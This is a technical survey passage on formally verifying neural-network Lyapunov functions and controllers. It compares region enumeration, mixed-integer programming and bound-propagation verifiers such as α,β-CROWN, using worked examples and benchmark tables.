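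### Checking the same function with different tools

In the second set of benchmarks, every verifier checks the same V, so differences in training and network size don't affect the result. The two competitors, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, came first and second in the 2026 VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers. The table shows times in seconds for valid Lyapunov functions.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
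|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Two-joint arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model, 5 groups | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model, 10 groups | 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | about 3 |

Listing the regions may not save time when the dynamics are easy to bound over large boxes, as the Lorenz result shows. Hyperlyve still has to visit all 10,868 regions of that system's V. On the arm, where bounding is much harder, dealing with the kinks of V first saves far more time than listing the regions takes.

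Hyperlyve also has an advantage late in training, when few violations remain. For an early candidate V for the arm, all three tools found a first violation in under three seconds. A later candidate had a violation in only one region. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 3,160, while Vibecheck didn't find it within an hour.

### Boxes around slanted regions

Hyperlyve uses bounds that hold over boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and such boxes fit slanted regions badly. For example, in the thin strip of the unit square where x₁ and x₂ differ by at most 0.01, an upper bound of x₁ − x₂ − 0.05 on V's rate of change would never exceed −0.04, which would prove the decrease condition there. But the smallest box containing the strip is the whole square, where the same bound reaches 0.95 at the corner (1, 0), outside the strip.

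A program that evaluates the bound only over boxes has to split the square into dozens of small boxes along the diagonal before the bound is negative on each one. A smaller margin requires smaller boxes. A single linear program over the strip gives −0.04.

*Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) studies this step separately, and Hyperlyve uses the same technique. A region that touches the equilibrium is not convex once the program removes the small excluded cube around the origin. Fit-LRP divides such a region into convex pieces, solves one linear program for each and takes the largest result. The bound itself still comes from a box, which may need to be split if the dynamics curve strongly inside it.

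One test checks a speed limit for one spacecraft approaching another, where the allowed positions and velocities form octagons. For the diagonal sides, the standard method obtained an upper bound of +23.1, at a corner of the box that lies outside the octagon. The exact linear programs gave −0.82, so those cases needed no splitting.

They also tested a V with 3,068 regions for the two-joint arm. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for each of four methods. The times were measured on one processor core, except in the first row, which used a GPU.

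| Method | Subproblems, all regions | Subproblems, hardest region | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN on the whole domain | 56.5 million | – | 27,205 |
| α,β-CROWN on each region | 303,942 | 36,372 | 9,701 |
| α,β-CROWN on each region, with exact linear programs | 167,795 | 2,198 | 8,806 |
| Simple splitting on each region, with exact linear programs | 135,290 | 1,853 | 8,253 |

Working region by region saves most of the time. Exact linear programs save only another 9% to 15% in total, but they help greatly with the hardest regions. The region that needed 36,372 subproblems needed 1,890 with exact linear programs inside α,β-CROWN, and its time fell from 103 seconds to 10. This matters when many processors share the work, because the whole check can't finish before its slowest region does.

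The hardest region to check was larger than about three-quarters of the others. It had 11 slanted facets, and V decreased there by 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, the smallest margin of any region. This is one region of one system, but it suggests that a small region doesn't necessarily take long to check. Small regions add to the total checking time mainly because there are many of them, while a large region with a small margin can take longer than thousands of easy ones.

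### Regions too thin to list

Hyperlyve discards regions thinner than a tolerance without checking them. Its search also does not continue through a discarded region, so it can miss the regions on the other side.

Suppose two second-layer neurons are near-duplicates, and their boundaries run side by side across a parent region, closer together than the tolerance. Every region in the strip between them is then too thin to keep. If the search starts to the left of the strip, it crosses the first boundary, discards the thin regions it finds and never reaches the right-hand side, which could go unchecked however large it is.

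Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their search finds every region, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic and no tolerance. Two features of the program reduce the risk. It flips all neurons that share a boundary together, so if it treats the near-duplicates as identical, it crosses both boundaries at once. In the first layer, it also starts from states sampled throughout the domain, which would normally include states on both sides of a strip, but in deeper layers the published algorithm starts from one region per parent.

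Ordinary training can produce near-duplicate neurons, so this case is worth testing. In low dimensions, a simple safeguard would be to check that the volumes of the listed regions add up to the volume of the domain. Another would be to continue the search through thin regions and discard them only afterwards.

### What a ReLU controller would add

The neural controllers in the Hyperlyve and Fit-LRP experiments use tanh, a smooth activation, and Hyperlyve's theory assumes that the closed loop is continuously differentiable. A closed loop with a ReLU controller usually isn't. The theory does not need this assumption, because the argument in the previous section requires only continuous dynamics and a definite margin. The difficulty with ReLU controllers is practical, because they have their own linear regions, and the kinks between these can lie inside the regions of V.

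One solution, used by Samanipour and Poonawala, is to subdivide the regions so that both V and the controller are affine on each one. For the arm's four state variables, a one-layer V with 16 neurons has at most 2,517 regions. Adding the boundaries of a one-layer ReLU controller with 64 neurons raises the maximum to about 1.7 million, more than 600 times as many. Hyperlyve could probably list that many regions within minutes, but checking them at the rate it achieved on the arm, about 0.05 seconds per region, would take around 22 hours. The checks might be faster, because the controller would be affine in each region and only the arm's own dynamics would need bounds.

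The alternative is to keep only the regions of V and bound the ReLU controller over boxes, as Hyperlyve does with tanh controllers. The number of regions then stays the same, but the bounds for each box must allow for every controller neuron that could be either on or off within that box.

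## Can the regions be handled by mixed-integer optimisation?

Mixed-integer optimization can check a Lyapunov function without listing its linear regions. It gives each neuron an on/off variable, and a solver searches for the state that most violates the Lyapunov conditions, often discarding many regions at once. Researchers have certified systems with up to 12 state variables this way, using networks with about 80 neurons in total. The difficulty depends mainly on how many neurons the solver has to try both on and off, and closely packed region boundaries keep that number high.

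### One on/off variable per neuron

Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, describe its output y = max(0, z) exactly, using four linear inequalities and a variable t that can only be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

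If t = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If t = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off.

A neuron whose bounds are both positive or both negative needs no binary variable, because it never switches. The other neurons are undecided, and k of them have up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations. Only the combinations that occur at some state are linear regions. The three-neuron controller from the first section has eight combinations but only seven regions, and a linear program can rule out the eighth. The pendulum network of Robinson and colleagues, with 20 neurons, has up to 1,048,576 combinations but only 116 regions.

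### Searching for the worst violation

In discrete time, a Lyapunov check with a fixed rate of decrease ε₂ becomes the problem

maximize V(f(x)) − V(x) + ε₂V(x) over all states x in the box.

The expression is zero at the equilibrium, so its maximum over the box is at least zero. If the maximum is exactly zero, the decrease condition holds throughout the box. If it is positive, the state where it occurs is the worst counterexample. When the controller, the dynamics and V are all ReLU networks, the expression is piecewise affine, and the encoding turns the search for its maximum into a mixed-integer linear program. A similar program checks that V is positive.

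The solver starts by letting every t take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program whose maximum is at least as large as the true one, so if it is zero or less, the true maximum is too and the solver can stop. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, sets its t to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, and repeats the calculation in each. It closes a branch, which can cover thousands of regions, when the bound there is no longer positive or when no state fits the choices made so far.

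### Loose bounds and crowded boundaries

Loose values of l and u leave the solver with more branches to search. For example, the function max(0, x) − 0.5x − 0.6 has a maximum of −0.1 for x between −1 and 1. When t can take any value between 0 and 1, the neuron's output can be as high as u(x − l)/(u − l). With the exact bounds, −1 and 1, this limit is (x + 1)/2 and the relaxed maximum is −0.1, so the solver finishes without branching. With bounds of −2 and 2, the limit is (x + 2)/2 and the relaxed maximum rises to +0.4. The solver then has to consider the neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and each case may need further splits on other neurons.

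Dai and colleagues list interval arithmetic, a linear program, and a small mixed-integer program for each neuron as ways to compute the bounds. Interval arithmetic is the fastest but doesn't account for how neurons depend on each other. For example, the second-layer neuron added to the three-neuron controller has the input 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − 0.6. On the box from −1 to 1, interval arithmetic gives this input a range from −2.1 to 2.4, but the true range is from −0.6 to 1.4, because h₃ can only be large when h₁ or h₂ is. When the neuron's input is zero, its true output is also zero, but the relaxed output can reach 1.12 with the interval bounds and 0.42 with the exact ones. Chen and colleagues note that tighter bounds let the solver discard branches sooner but take longer to compute.

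Bounds that are too narrow are worse than bounds that are too wide, because they exclude real states from the search and make the check unsound. Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, note that no fixed large number is safe, since scaling up a Lyapunov function gives another valid one with larger values inside the network. They use interval arithmetic to compute the widest range of any layer, then apply it to every neuron. This is sound but loose, and it assigns an on/off variable even to neurons that never switch.

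Closely packed boundaries leave many neurons undecided in the same small area. Suppose ten neurons switch on at x = 0.50, 0.51, and so on up to 0.59. They create 11 regions but have 1,024 on/off combinations. Setting the first neuron to "on" leaves the other nine undecided. Setting it to "off" limits x to at most 0.50, so the others must also be off, but the solver benefits fully only if it recomputes their bounds. If it keeps the bounds computed for x between 0 and 1, the relaxed output of the last neuron at x = 0.50 could still be as high as 0.205.

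The same problem is unavoidable at the equilibrium when V is a ReLU network. Many neurons' boundaries must meet there, so those neurons are undecided in every box around it, however small. The one-layer V that the lightly damped pendulum needs has 44 boundaries through the equilibrium. They form only 88 regions, but the 44 neurons have about 1.8 × 10¹³ on/off combinations.

### Finding V for a given controller

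Chen and colleagues look for a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx for a piecewise affine system with a trained ReLU controller. At any fixed state, the change in V is linear in the entries of P, so each sampled state excludes a half-space of candidate matrices, and the remaining candidates form a convex set. A learner proposes a matrix at the centre of this set, and a mixed-integer solver finds the state where V rises most. Adding that state to the samples excludes the proposed matrix and a large part of the set.

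This loop always ends if the set of valid matrices contains a ball of positive radius. If there are no valid matrices, the loop may run forever, but an empty candidate set proves that no V of this form exists.

Their second form of V applies a quadratic function to the current state and the next one together:

V(x) = [x, f(x)]ᵀ P [x, f(x)].

This V is piecewise quadratic, with pieces that follow the regions of the closed loop, but P has only 10 unknowns for two state variables. The method needs no list of regions or transitions. However, the decrease condition now involves the state two steps ahead, so the program must contain two copies of the controller.

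The table shows results for two systems, each with two state variables. Both controllers imitate a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead every time it chooses a command. The scale is the largest factor, up to 1, by which the researchers could resize a reference region and still find a valid V.

| System | Controller neurons | Form of V | Scale | Rounds | Solver time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
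| Double integrator | 30 | Quadratic | 0.89 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Double integrator | 30 | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 5 | 51.4 |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | 40 | Quadratic | 0.81 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | 40 | Piecewise quadratic | 1.00 | 9 | 124.2 |

The second copy of the controller increased the solver time per round from about 1 second to between 10 and 14 seconds. These times are outdated because they come from a 2020 solver on a desktop processor, but the ratio shows how quickly solver time can grow with the number of neurons.

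The check excludes a small box around the origin, inside which the closed loop is linear. For the double integrator, the box extends 0.0172 in each direction, and the quadratic V falls least at a state on its edge, by only 7 × 10⁻⁷. V also decreases everywhere inside this box except at the origin, because in a linear system the change in a quadratic V scales with the square of the distance from the origin, so a decrease everywhere on the edge implies a decrease inside. We confirmed this by substituting the published matrices into the decrease condition.

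### Training the controller and V together

In their 2021 paper, Dai and colleagues train the controller and V together, using a third network as a fixed model of the dynamics. Four of them had found neural Lyapunov functions for piecewise linear systems in a 2020 paper. The 2021 networks are small. The table gives the number of neurons in each hidden layer and in the decrease check, where V counts twice because it appears at both the current state and the next one.

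| System | State variables | Dynamics | Controller | V | Neurons in the check | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 46 | up to 3 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 72 | 1 day |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 116 | 3 days |

The shorter times in the first section came from smaller boxes. On a box with 1/25 of the area, the pendulum took a few minutes. A larger box takes longer at least partly because it widens the neurons' bounds and leaves more neurons undecided.

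Small networks can still be useful. In the planar quadrotor simulations mentioned in the first section, the 10-neuron network succeeded from 9,996 of the 10,000 starting states, and a standard linear controller succeeded from 8,078. The linear controller often failed because it commanded more thrust than the motors could produce.

V is a network's output, shifted to be zero at the equilibrium, plus the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx, where R is an invertible matrix. The absolute values give V a corner at the equilibrium, which every piecewise affine Lyapunov function must have.

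One of their two training methods reduces the worst violation directly. After the solver finds the worst state, the program fixes every on/off variable at its current value and keeps only the constraints that hold with equality. The violation is then the solution of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the network weights, so the program can calculate the gradient of the violation and adjust the weights to reduce it.

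Training stops when the worst violation is around 10⁻⁶, because the solver cannot reliably distinguish smaller values from zero. The proof then shows only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/ε₂, which is 10⁻⁴ if V is required to decrease by 1% per step (ε₂ = 0.01).

Dai and colleagues call scalability the biggest challenge of their approach. The number of on/off variables grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with that number. In practice, the solver usually skips most of the combinations of on/off values.

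### Using the equations of motion

Wu and colleagues' method does not need a network model of the dynamics. It divides the box into cells and replaces the equations of motion in each cell with linear lower and upper bounds. The solver may place the next state anywhere between these bounds. If the solver finds no violation, the condition also holds for the true equations. If it finds a violation that does not occur under the true equations, the program splits the cell and computes tighter bounds.

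The tightness of these bounds matters a great deal. For sin x between 0 and 0.5, bounds based only on the largest slope allow any value from −x to x, a range of width 1 at x = 0.5. Bounding the curve instead with a straight line through its endpoints and a tangent above it leaves a gap of at most about 0.01. Wu and colleagues use such lines when the function bends in only one direction within the cell.

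The method was tested on four systems, with ReLU networks for V and the controller. The percentages compare the average certified region with the box on which the decrease condition holds.

| System | State variables | Average time | Certified share of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.1 seconds | 11% |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 9.8 seconds | 22% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.9 hours | 0.13% |
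| Planar drone | 6 | 13 hours | 0.017% |

The shares fall partly because the number of dimensions rises. A cube that fills 0.017% of a six-dimensional box still has sides about 24% as long as the box's. Even so, proving the decrease condition on the whole box guaranteed convergence only from a much smaller region.

Most of the training used a quick gradient search for counterexamples, with the mixed-integer solver as a final check. When the solver was used to find every counterexample, the average time for the pendulum rose to more than 300 seconds, and only 10% of the path-following runs succeeded, compared with 100% before. Replacing the mixed-integer solver with dReal brought the pendulum time to 6.0 seconds, slightly faster than the original method, but dReal did not finish the cart within two hours or the drone within 24 hours.

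All these proofs exclude a box of radius 0.1 around the equilibrium. Outside it, V must fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at each step, so a trajectory starting at x₀ reaches the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps.

Wu and colleagues also guard against jumps over the boundary of the checked box, which the first section described. They take V's minimum over the boundary and a surrounding shell that contains every point outside the box that the system can reach in one step, whereas Dai and colleagues take it over the boundary alone.

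If the closed loop is continuous, such a jump can only start from a part of the sublevel set that is not connected to the equilibrium. One step maps a connected set around the equilibrium to another connected set that contains the equilibrium. To extend outside the box, the new set would have to cross the boundary, where V is too high. The minimum of V on the boundary is therefore enough if we keep only the part of the sublevel set connected to the equilibrium.

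### A certificate that is positive by construction

Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, design V so that it rises along every straight line out from the origin. Their network adds up increasing functions of the state's components in several directions. With the directions (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), a simple example is

V = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

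At every state except the origin, at least one of the three terms is positive, so V is positive by construction and only the decrease condition needs a mixed-integer program. Each sublevel set is also connected, because V decreases along the straight line from any state in the set to the origin.

The directions have to surround the origin, but the paper requires only the weaker condition that the origin lie in their convex hull. If all the directions lay along the x₁ axis, V would not depend on x₂ and would be zero at (0, 1). The full design avoids this by adding the same kind of absolute-value term that Dai and colleagues use.

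Wang and colleagues report that this design halves the training time compared with Dai and colleagues' method, which they attribute to the smaller range of functions to search. They tested it on systems with two to four state variables. The restriction also excludes some valid Lyapunov functions, because the network cannot represent functions that dip along a line out from the origin.

The design also makes it easier to enlarge the certified region. The method trains the controller and V on a sublevel set instead of a fixed box. It then uses another mixed-integer program to find the largest cube that fits inside the set, changes the weights to make that cube larger, and trains again.

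### Comparing the network with a known controller

There is no need to search for a new V if the network is close enough to a controller already known to be stable. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2023) uses a solver to find the largest difference between the two controllers' commands. If this difference is small enough, the network also stabilizes the system.

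The upright pendulum shows how such a comparison works, although it is a continuous-time example. With the reference torque −2x₁, the quadratic V from the first section tolerates any error smaller than a quarter of |x|. A mixed-integer program can check whether the controller network's error stays below this limit without including a network for V.

This approach suits networks trained to imitate another controller, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It can reject a good controller that behaves differently from the reference. For example, the torque −3x₁ also stabilizes the linearized pendulum, but at (1, 0) it differs from the reference by 1, four times the allowed error.

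### Does a proof about the model apply to the machine?

When the dynamics are a network fitted to data, the mixed-integer proof shows that the model is stable. To extend it to the machine, we need a bound on the model's error. Suppose that the machine's next state is never more than e away from the model's prediction, and that V changes by at most L times the distance between two states. For the machine,

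V(next state) ≤ (1 − ε₂)V(x) + Le.

V is therefore certain to fall only where it is greater than Le/ε₂. For example, let L = 1 and ε₂ = 0.01. With an error e of 0.001, about the root mean square error of Dai and colleagues' smaller models, V is certain to fall only where it is greater than 0.1. Their 12-state quadrotor model has a root mean square error of about 0.01, which would raise this threshold to 1. If the certified set contains only states with V below 1, the proof guarantees nothing about the real quadrotor.

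Even these figures are optimistic, because the argument depends on the largest error anywhere in the set, and training measures only the average error. If the true equations are known, a verifier can bound the difference between them and the network, but this requires another check over the whole set. If engineers have only measurements, they also have to assume a limit on how much the machine's behaviour can change between measured states.

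The same gap exists without a learned model. Chen and colleagues linearize their pendulum around the upright position before adding the wall, so their proof does not cover the full nonlinear motion. Wu and colleagues keep the nonlinear equations but advance them in steps of 0.05 seconds, so their proof covers that discrete-time approximation but not the motion between steps.

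## Can bounds over boxes of states replace a list of regions?

Bound propagation computes a guaranteed bound on the decrease condition over a box of states, whatever linear regions the box contains. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the box and computes a bound for each piece. Researchers have proved stability this way for closed loops with up to eight dimensions, including some in which the controller receives only part of the state. The method needs no list of regions, but it may still need very small boxes where region boundaries are closely packed.

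### Two lines around a kink

Suppose that a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 over a box, so that the neuron is undecided. Its output max(0, z) then lies below the same line as in the mixed-integer relaxation,

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. A neuron that stays on or off throughout the box needs no such lines, because its output is exactly z or 0.

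The gap between the upper line and the true output is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l), at most a quarter of the width u − l. Halving the box roughly halves the gap for neurons that remain undecided and removes it for the others.

To bound a network's output from above, the program starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its linear upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its linear lower bound. The result is a linear function of the state, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the box maximizes it. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, so a GPU can process many boxes at once.

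This method is called CROWN. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines it with repeated splitting, or branch and bound. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier adjusts by gradient steps to tighten the bound.

### A box that fails and two halves that pass

Take the closed loop x_next = 0.8x and, for positive x, let V = x + 4·max(0, x − 1). In one step V changes by

−0.2x + 4h₁ − 4h₂, where h₁ = max(0, 0.8x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1).

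V has only one neuron, but it appears twice in the decrease condition, which compares V at two states. At every state from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, V falls by at least 0.1. The table shows what the program can prove.

| Box | h₁ | h₂ | Bound on the change in V | Largest value of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | at most 0.2x − 0.1 | at least α(x − 1) | 0.6x − 0.4 − 4α(x − 1) | 0.2 at best |
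| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.2x | −0.1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | at most 0.4x − 0.4 | x − 1 | −2.6x + 2.4 | −0.2 |

On the whole box, the bound equals 0.2 at x = 1 for every slope α, so it cannot prove the decrease. Splitting the box in half lets the bound prove the decrease on each half. In the right half, h₁ is still undecided because it switches on at x = 1.25, but the bound's remaining slack is smaller than the margin. Two boxes are therefore enough to verify three linear regions.

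Separate intervals for V at the current and next states would allow V to rise by 0.3 even in the left half.

### Splitting the box or splitting a neuron

A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop* that this may not tighten the bound, because bound propagation handles each neuron independently.

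In the example, suppose the program sets h₂ to "on" but keeps the box from 0.5 to 1.5. It replaces h₂ with x − 1, and the bound becomes 3.6 − 3.4x, which reaches 1.9 at x = 0.5. This is worse than the bound before the split, because the box still includes states with x < 1, where h₂ is off.

The β in α,β-CROWN is a multiplier that brings this fact back into the bound. In the "on" case x − 1 is never negative, so the program can add β(x − 1) to the upper bound and the bound stays valid. With β = 3.4, the bound's maximum over the box falls to 0.2. The proof still fails because the line for h₁ was drawn for the whole box. Recomputing the range of h₁ for x ≥ 1 lowers the maximum to −0.2.

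*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds a step of this kind to α,β-CROWN. It uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a box that no longer matter and to tighten the ranges of neurons. The constraints can come from neuron splits or from the bounds themselves. With α = 0, for example, the first bound in the table is 0.6x − 0.4, which is negative wherever x < 2/3, so the program can discard that part of the box.

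Stability checks usually split the box of states, because a machine has few state variables while an image has thousands of pixels. Even so, halving a box along every axis makes 4 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables, 64 for a planar quadrotor with six, and 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12.

### Why close boundaries need small boxes

The narrow spike from the first section, with c = 1, is

max(0, x − 0.52) − 2·max(0, x − 0.55) + max(0, x − 0.58).

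Its true maximum is 0.03. The table gives the best bound the program can find on each of a series of shrinking boxes, all of which contain the peak.

| Box | Width | Best upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.034 |

The first split tightens the bound a lot, but the next two tighten it only a little because all three boundaries are still inside the box. The bound comes close to the true maximum only when the box is about as narrow as the group of boundaries.

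This happens because the three neurons have weights 1, −2 and 1, so their outputs largely cancel but their slacks add up. Near-duplicate neurons with weights of the same sign cause much less trouble, because together they behave almost like a single neuron. The number of regions in a box is therefore a poor guide to how many splits the box needs.

A discrete-time Lyapunov check always contains this kind of cancellation, because it subtracts V at the current state from V at the next. Every neuron of V appears twice with opposite signs, and the two copies switch at nearby states when the time step is short. In the example with x_next = 0.8x, a box centred on x = 1 passes with a width of up to 0.75. With x_next = 0.99x, the two copies of the neuron switch at 1 and about 1.01, V falls by 0.01 at x = 1, and the box can be only about 0.03 wide. The neurons of the controller, and of the dynamics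 model if it is a network, add more slack between the two copies.

### Checking only the set to be certified

A verifier can save many splits by ignoring states that the certificate does not need. To certify only the part of the box where V is below a threshold ρ, Yang and colleagues require each state x in the box to satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- V falls by at least a fraction κ of its value, and the next state is still in the box.
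- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the set to be certified.

α,β-CROWN bounds both conditions over each small box and moves on as soon as one of them holds throughout. It prefers to split boxes at the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes. To find the largest threshold ρ that passes, the program repeats the whole check for different values and narrows the range by bisection.

The training loss follows the same rule. It is positive only at states where V is below ρ and either V does not fall fast enough or the next state leaves the box. To find such states, the program starts from random points and takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). This search needs only gradients, and the slower verifier runs only after training.

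Another term rewards a certified set that covers chosen states, because the set's volume has no simple formula. A further term penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Yang and colleagues use this penalty to limit how steep the networks become, which makes the later verification easier. They don't report a run without it, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Results with full and partial measurements

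Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that cannot measure the whole state, which they describe as a first for neural Lyapunov control. Such a controller needs an observer, a second network that helps estimate the missing variables. The proof must cover every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions.

| System | Dimensions in the check | V | Controller neurons | Observer neurons | Verification time |
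|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Network: 16, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | – | 39 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Quadratic | 8, 8 | – | 1.1 hours |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | Quadratic | 8, 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Quadratic | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

The pendulum that measures only its angle has a motor limited to a third of the largest torque gravity can exert. The last quadrotor measures distances along six laser beams and must hold a constant height. Its box covers heights within 0.1 metres of the target, so the proof concerns small disturbances.

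On the planar quadrotor, when V had to decrease throughout the box, PGD kept finding violations during training and verification was impossible. When V had to decrease only within the certified set, training reached a point where PGD found no violations.

All these networks use leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope instead of zero slope when the neuron is off, so the networks are still piecewise affine. But V is a network only in the two smallest problems in the table. The paper also shows a neural V for a version of the pendulum problem where only the angle is measured and the motor is stronger. Both quadrotor proofs use a quadratic V, which has no kinks. These results are good evidence that bound propagation can handle a small piecewise affine controller, but they do not show that it can handle a piecewise affine V in six or eight dimensions.

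Yang and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained with the mixed-integer method of Wu and colleagues. It took 129 seconds for the pole balanced on a cart, compared with 448 for the mixed-integer verifier, and 217 seconds for the planar drone, compared with 1,935. The mixed-integer verifier was faster on the pendulum, taking 7.8 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 11.3 seconds, most of it to start up.

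This comparison exposed an error in the planar drone result reported in the previous section. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only states where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value, but their code excluded every state where at least one is. On a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, the intended excluded region is a millionth of the volume, while the actual one is about 47%. Yang and colleagues corrected the code and found that it could no longer finish training on this system, so the earlier success on the drone does not stand.

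### Estimating the stability boundary with Zubov's equation

Restricting the check to a sublevel set still leaves the engineer to choose the box. If the box is too small, it limits the certified region. If it is too large, most training samples come from states that no controller can recover. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, address this with a function W that equals 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. One form of Zubov's equation is

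∇W(x)·f(x) = −a(1 + W)(1 − W)|x|^p,

where a and p are positive constants. Its solution is the hyperbolic tangent of a times the integral of |x|^p along the trajectory that starts at x. The integral is finite if the trajectory converges quickly enough and infinite if it never converges, in which case W = 1.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ from the first section has an exact solution. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives

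W = x²/(2 − x²).

W is 0 at the origin, about 0.14 at x = 0.5, about 0.68 at x = 0.9, and exactly 1 at x = ±1, the true edge of the region of attraction. An ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² also decreases inside this region, but its values don't show where the region ends.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues fit a network V to this equation while also training the controller. They draw some samples inside the current estimate of the region and others from states where V is close to 1. Periodically, they simulate trajectories and enlarge the box to include every state that a converging trajectory visits. The second stage uses PGD to find and remove the remaining violations. Both stages are necessary for the pole on a cart. No run passed any of the checks without the first stage, or with random samples in place of the Zubov-guided ones.

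The proof is in continuous time, but V and the controller use smooth activations such as tanh, so the gradient of V has no jumps. Li and colleagues derived straight lines that bound the slope of tanh, a bell-shaped curve, from above and below. These bounds are tighter than those from combining simpler operations.

The verifier checks that V decreases wherever its value lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and that no trajectory can leave through the side of the box. If it finds a violation, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude it. The band between the thresholds only shrinks, so boxes that have already passed stay valid and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the check, as it would with bisection. The set where V is below c₁ replaces the ball that is usually excluded. In the systems with a full proof, this set takes up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

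### How far the continuous-time proofs reach

For systems with two state variables, α,β-CROWN finished in under four seconds, 30 to about 10,000 times as fast as the solver dReal. Its running time rises very steeply with the number of state variables.

| System | State variables | What α,β-CROWN proved | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Full condition | 3.8 s | 114 s |
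| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Full condition | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Full condition | 21 hours | No result |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Trajectories stay in one set | 58 hours | – |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the products in ∇V·f, which straight lines bound poorly. For the quadrotor, the verifier checked only states where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that trajectories starting where V is below 0.2 stay there, but not that they converge.

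The certified regions are much larger than before. For the pendulum with a strong motor, the average area is 2,947, compared with 71 for the method of Yang and colleagues. Their box for the pendulum has an area of 576, so a better controller alone could not have raised their result to 2,947.

The paper's largest reported improvement is for the planar quadrotor, where its region is 150,000 times the size of the best earlier one. A strong PGD attack found no violations in that region or in those for the other two six-state systems, but the paper does not formally verify any of the three. For the 12-state quadrotor, PGD still found violations, and the evidence is that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. These results suggest that the controllers work well but do not prove it.

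### Splitting the states in between

In a closed loop, looseness in one bound carries over to the next, because the program uses its bound on the controller's command to bound the next state, and uses that to bound the Lyapunov function V. Splitting the starting box tightens all three bounds, but many of the resulting boxes may be unnecessary if the looseness comes from only one of these steps.

Akinwande and colleagues let the verifier also split at intermediate states. In the example with V = x + 4·max(0, x − 1), it could split the next state at 1, which directly determines whether h₁ is active. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, estimates how much each possible split of a state or a neuron would improve the final bound and makes the best one. It also bounds functions of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, as a single unit. On a model of a wheeled vehicle, this took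 12 seconds instead of 88, but the resulting set of states was about three times as large.

CLIPPER checks whether every trajectory reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. It does not check Lyapunov conditions, and its guarantee does not cover what happens after those steps. On a set of 12 such problems, CLIPPER solved ten, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. The problems counted as solved include four where the required property is false and the tool only had to compute the reachable states. Both tools failed on a 12-state quadrotor.

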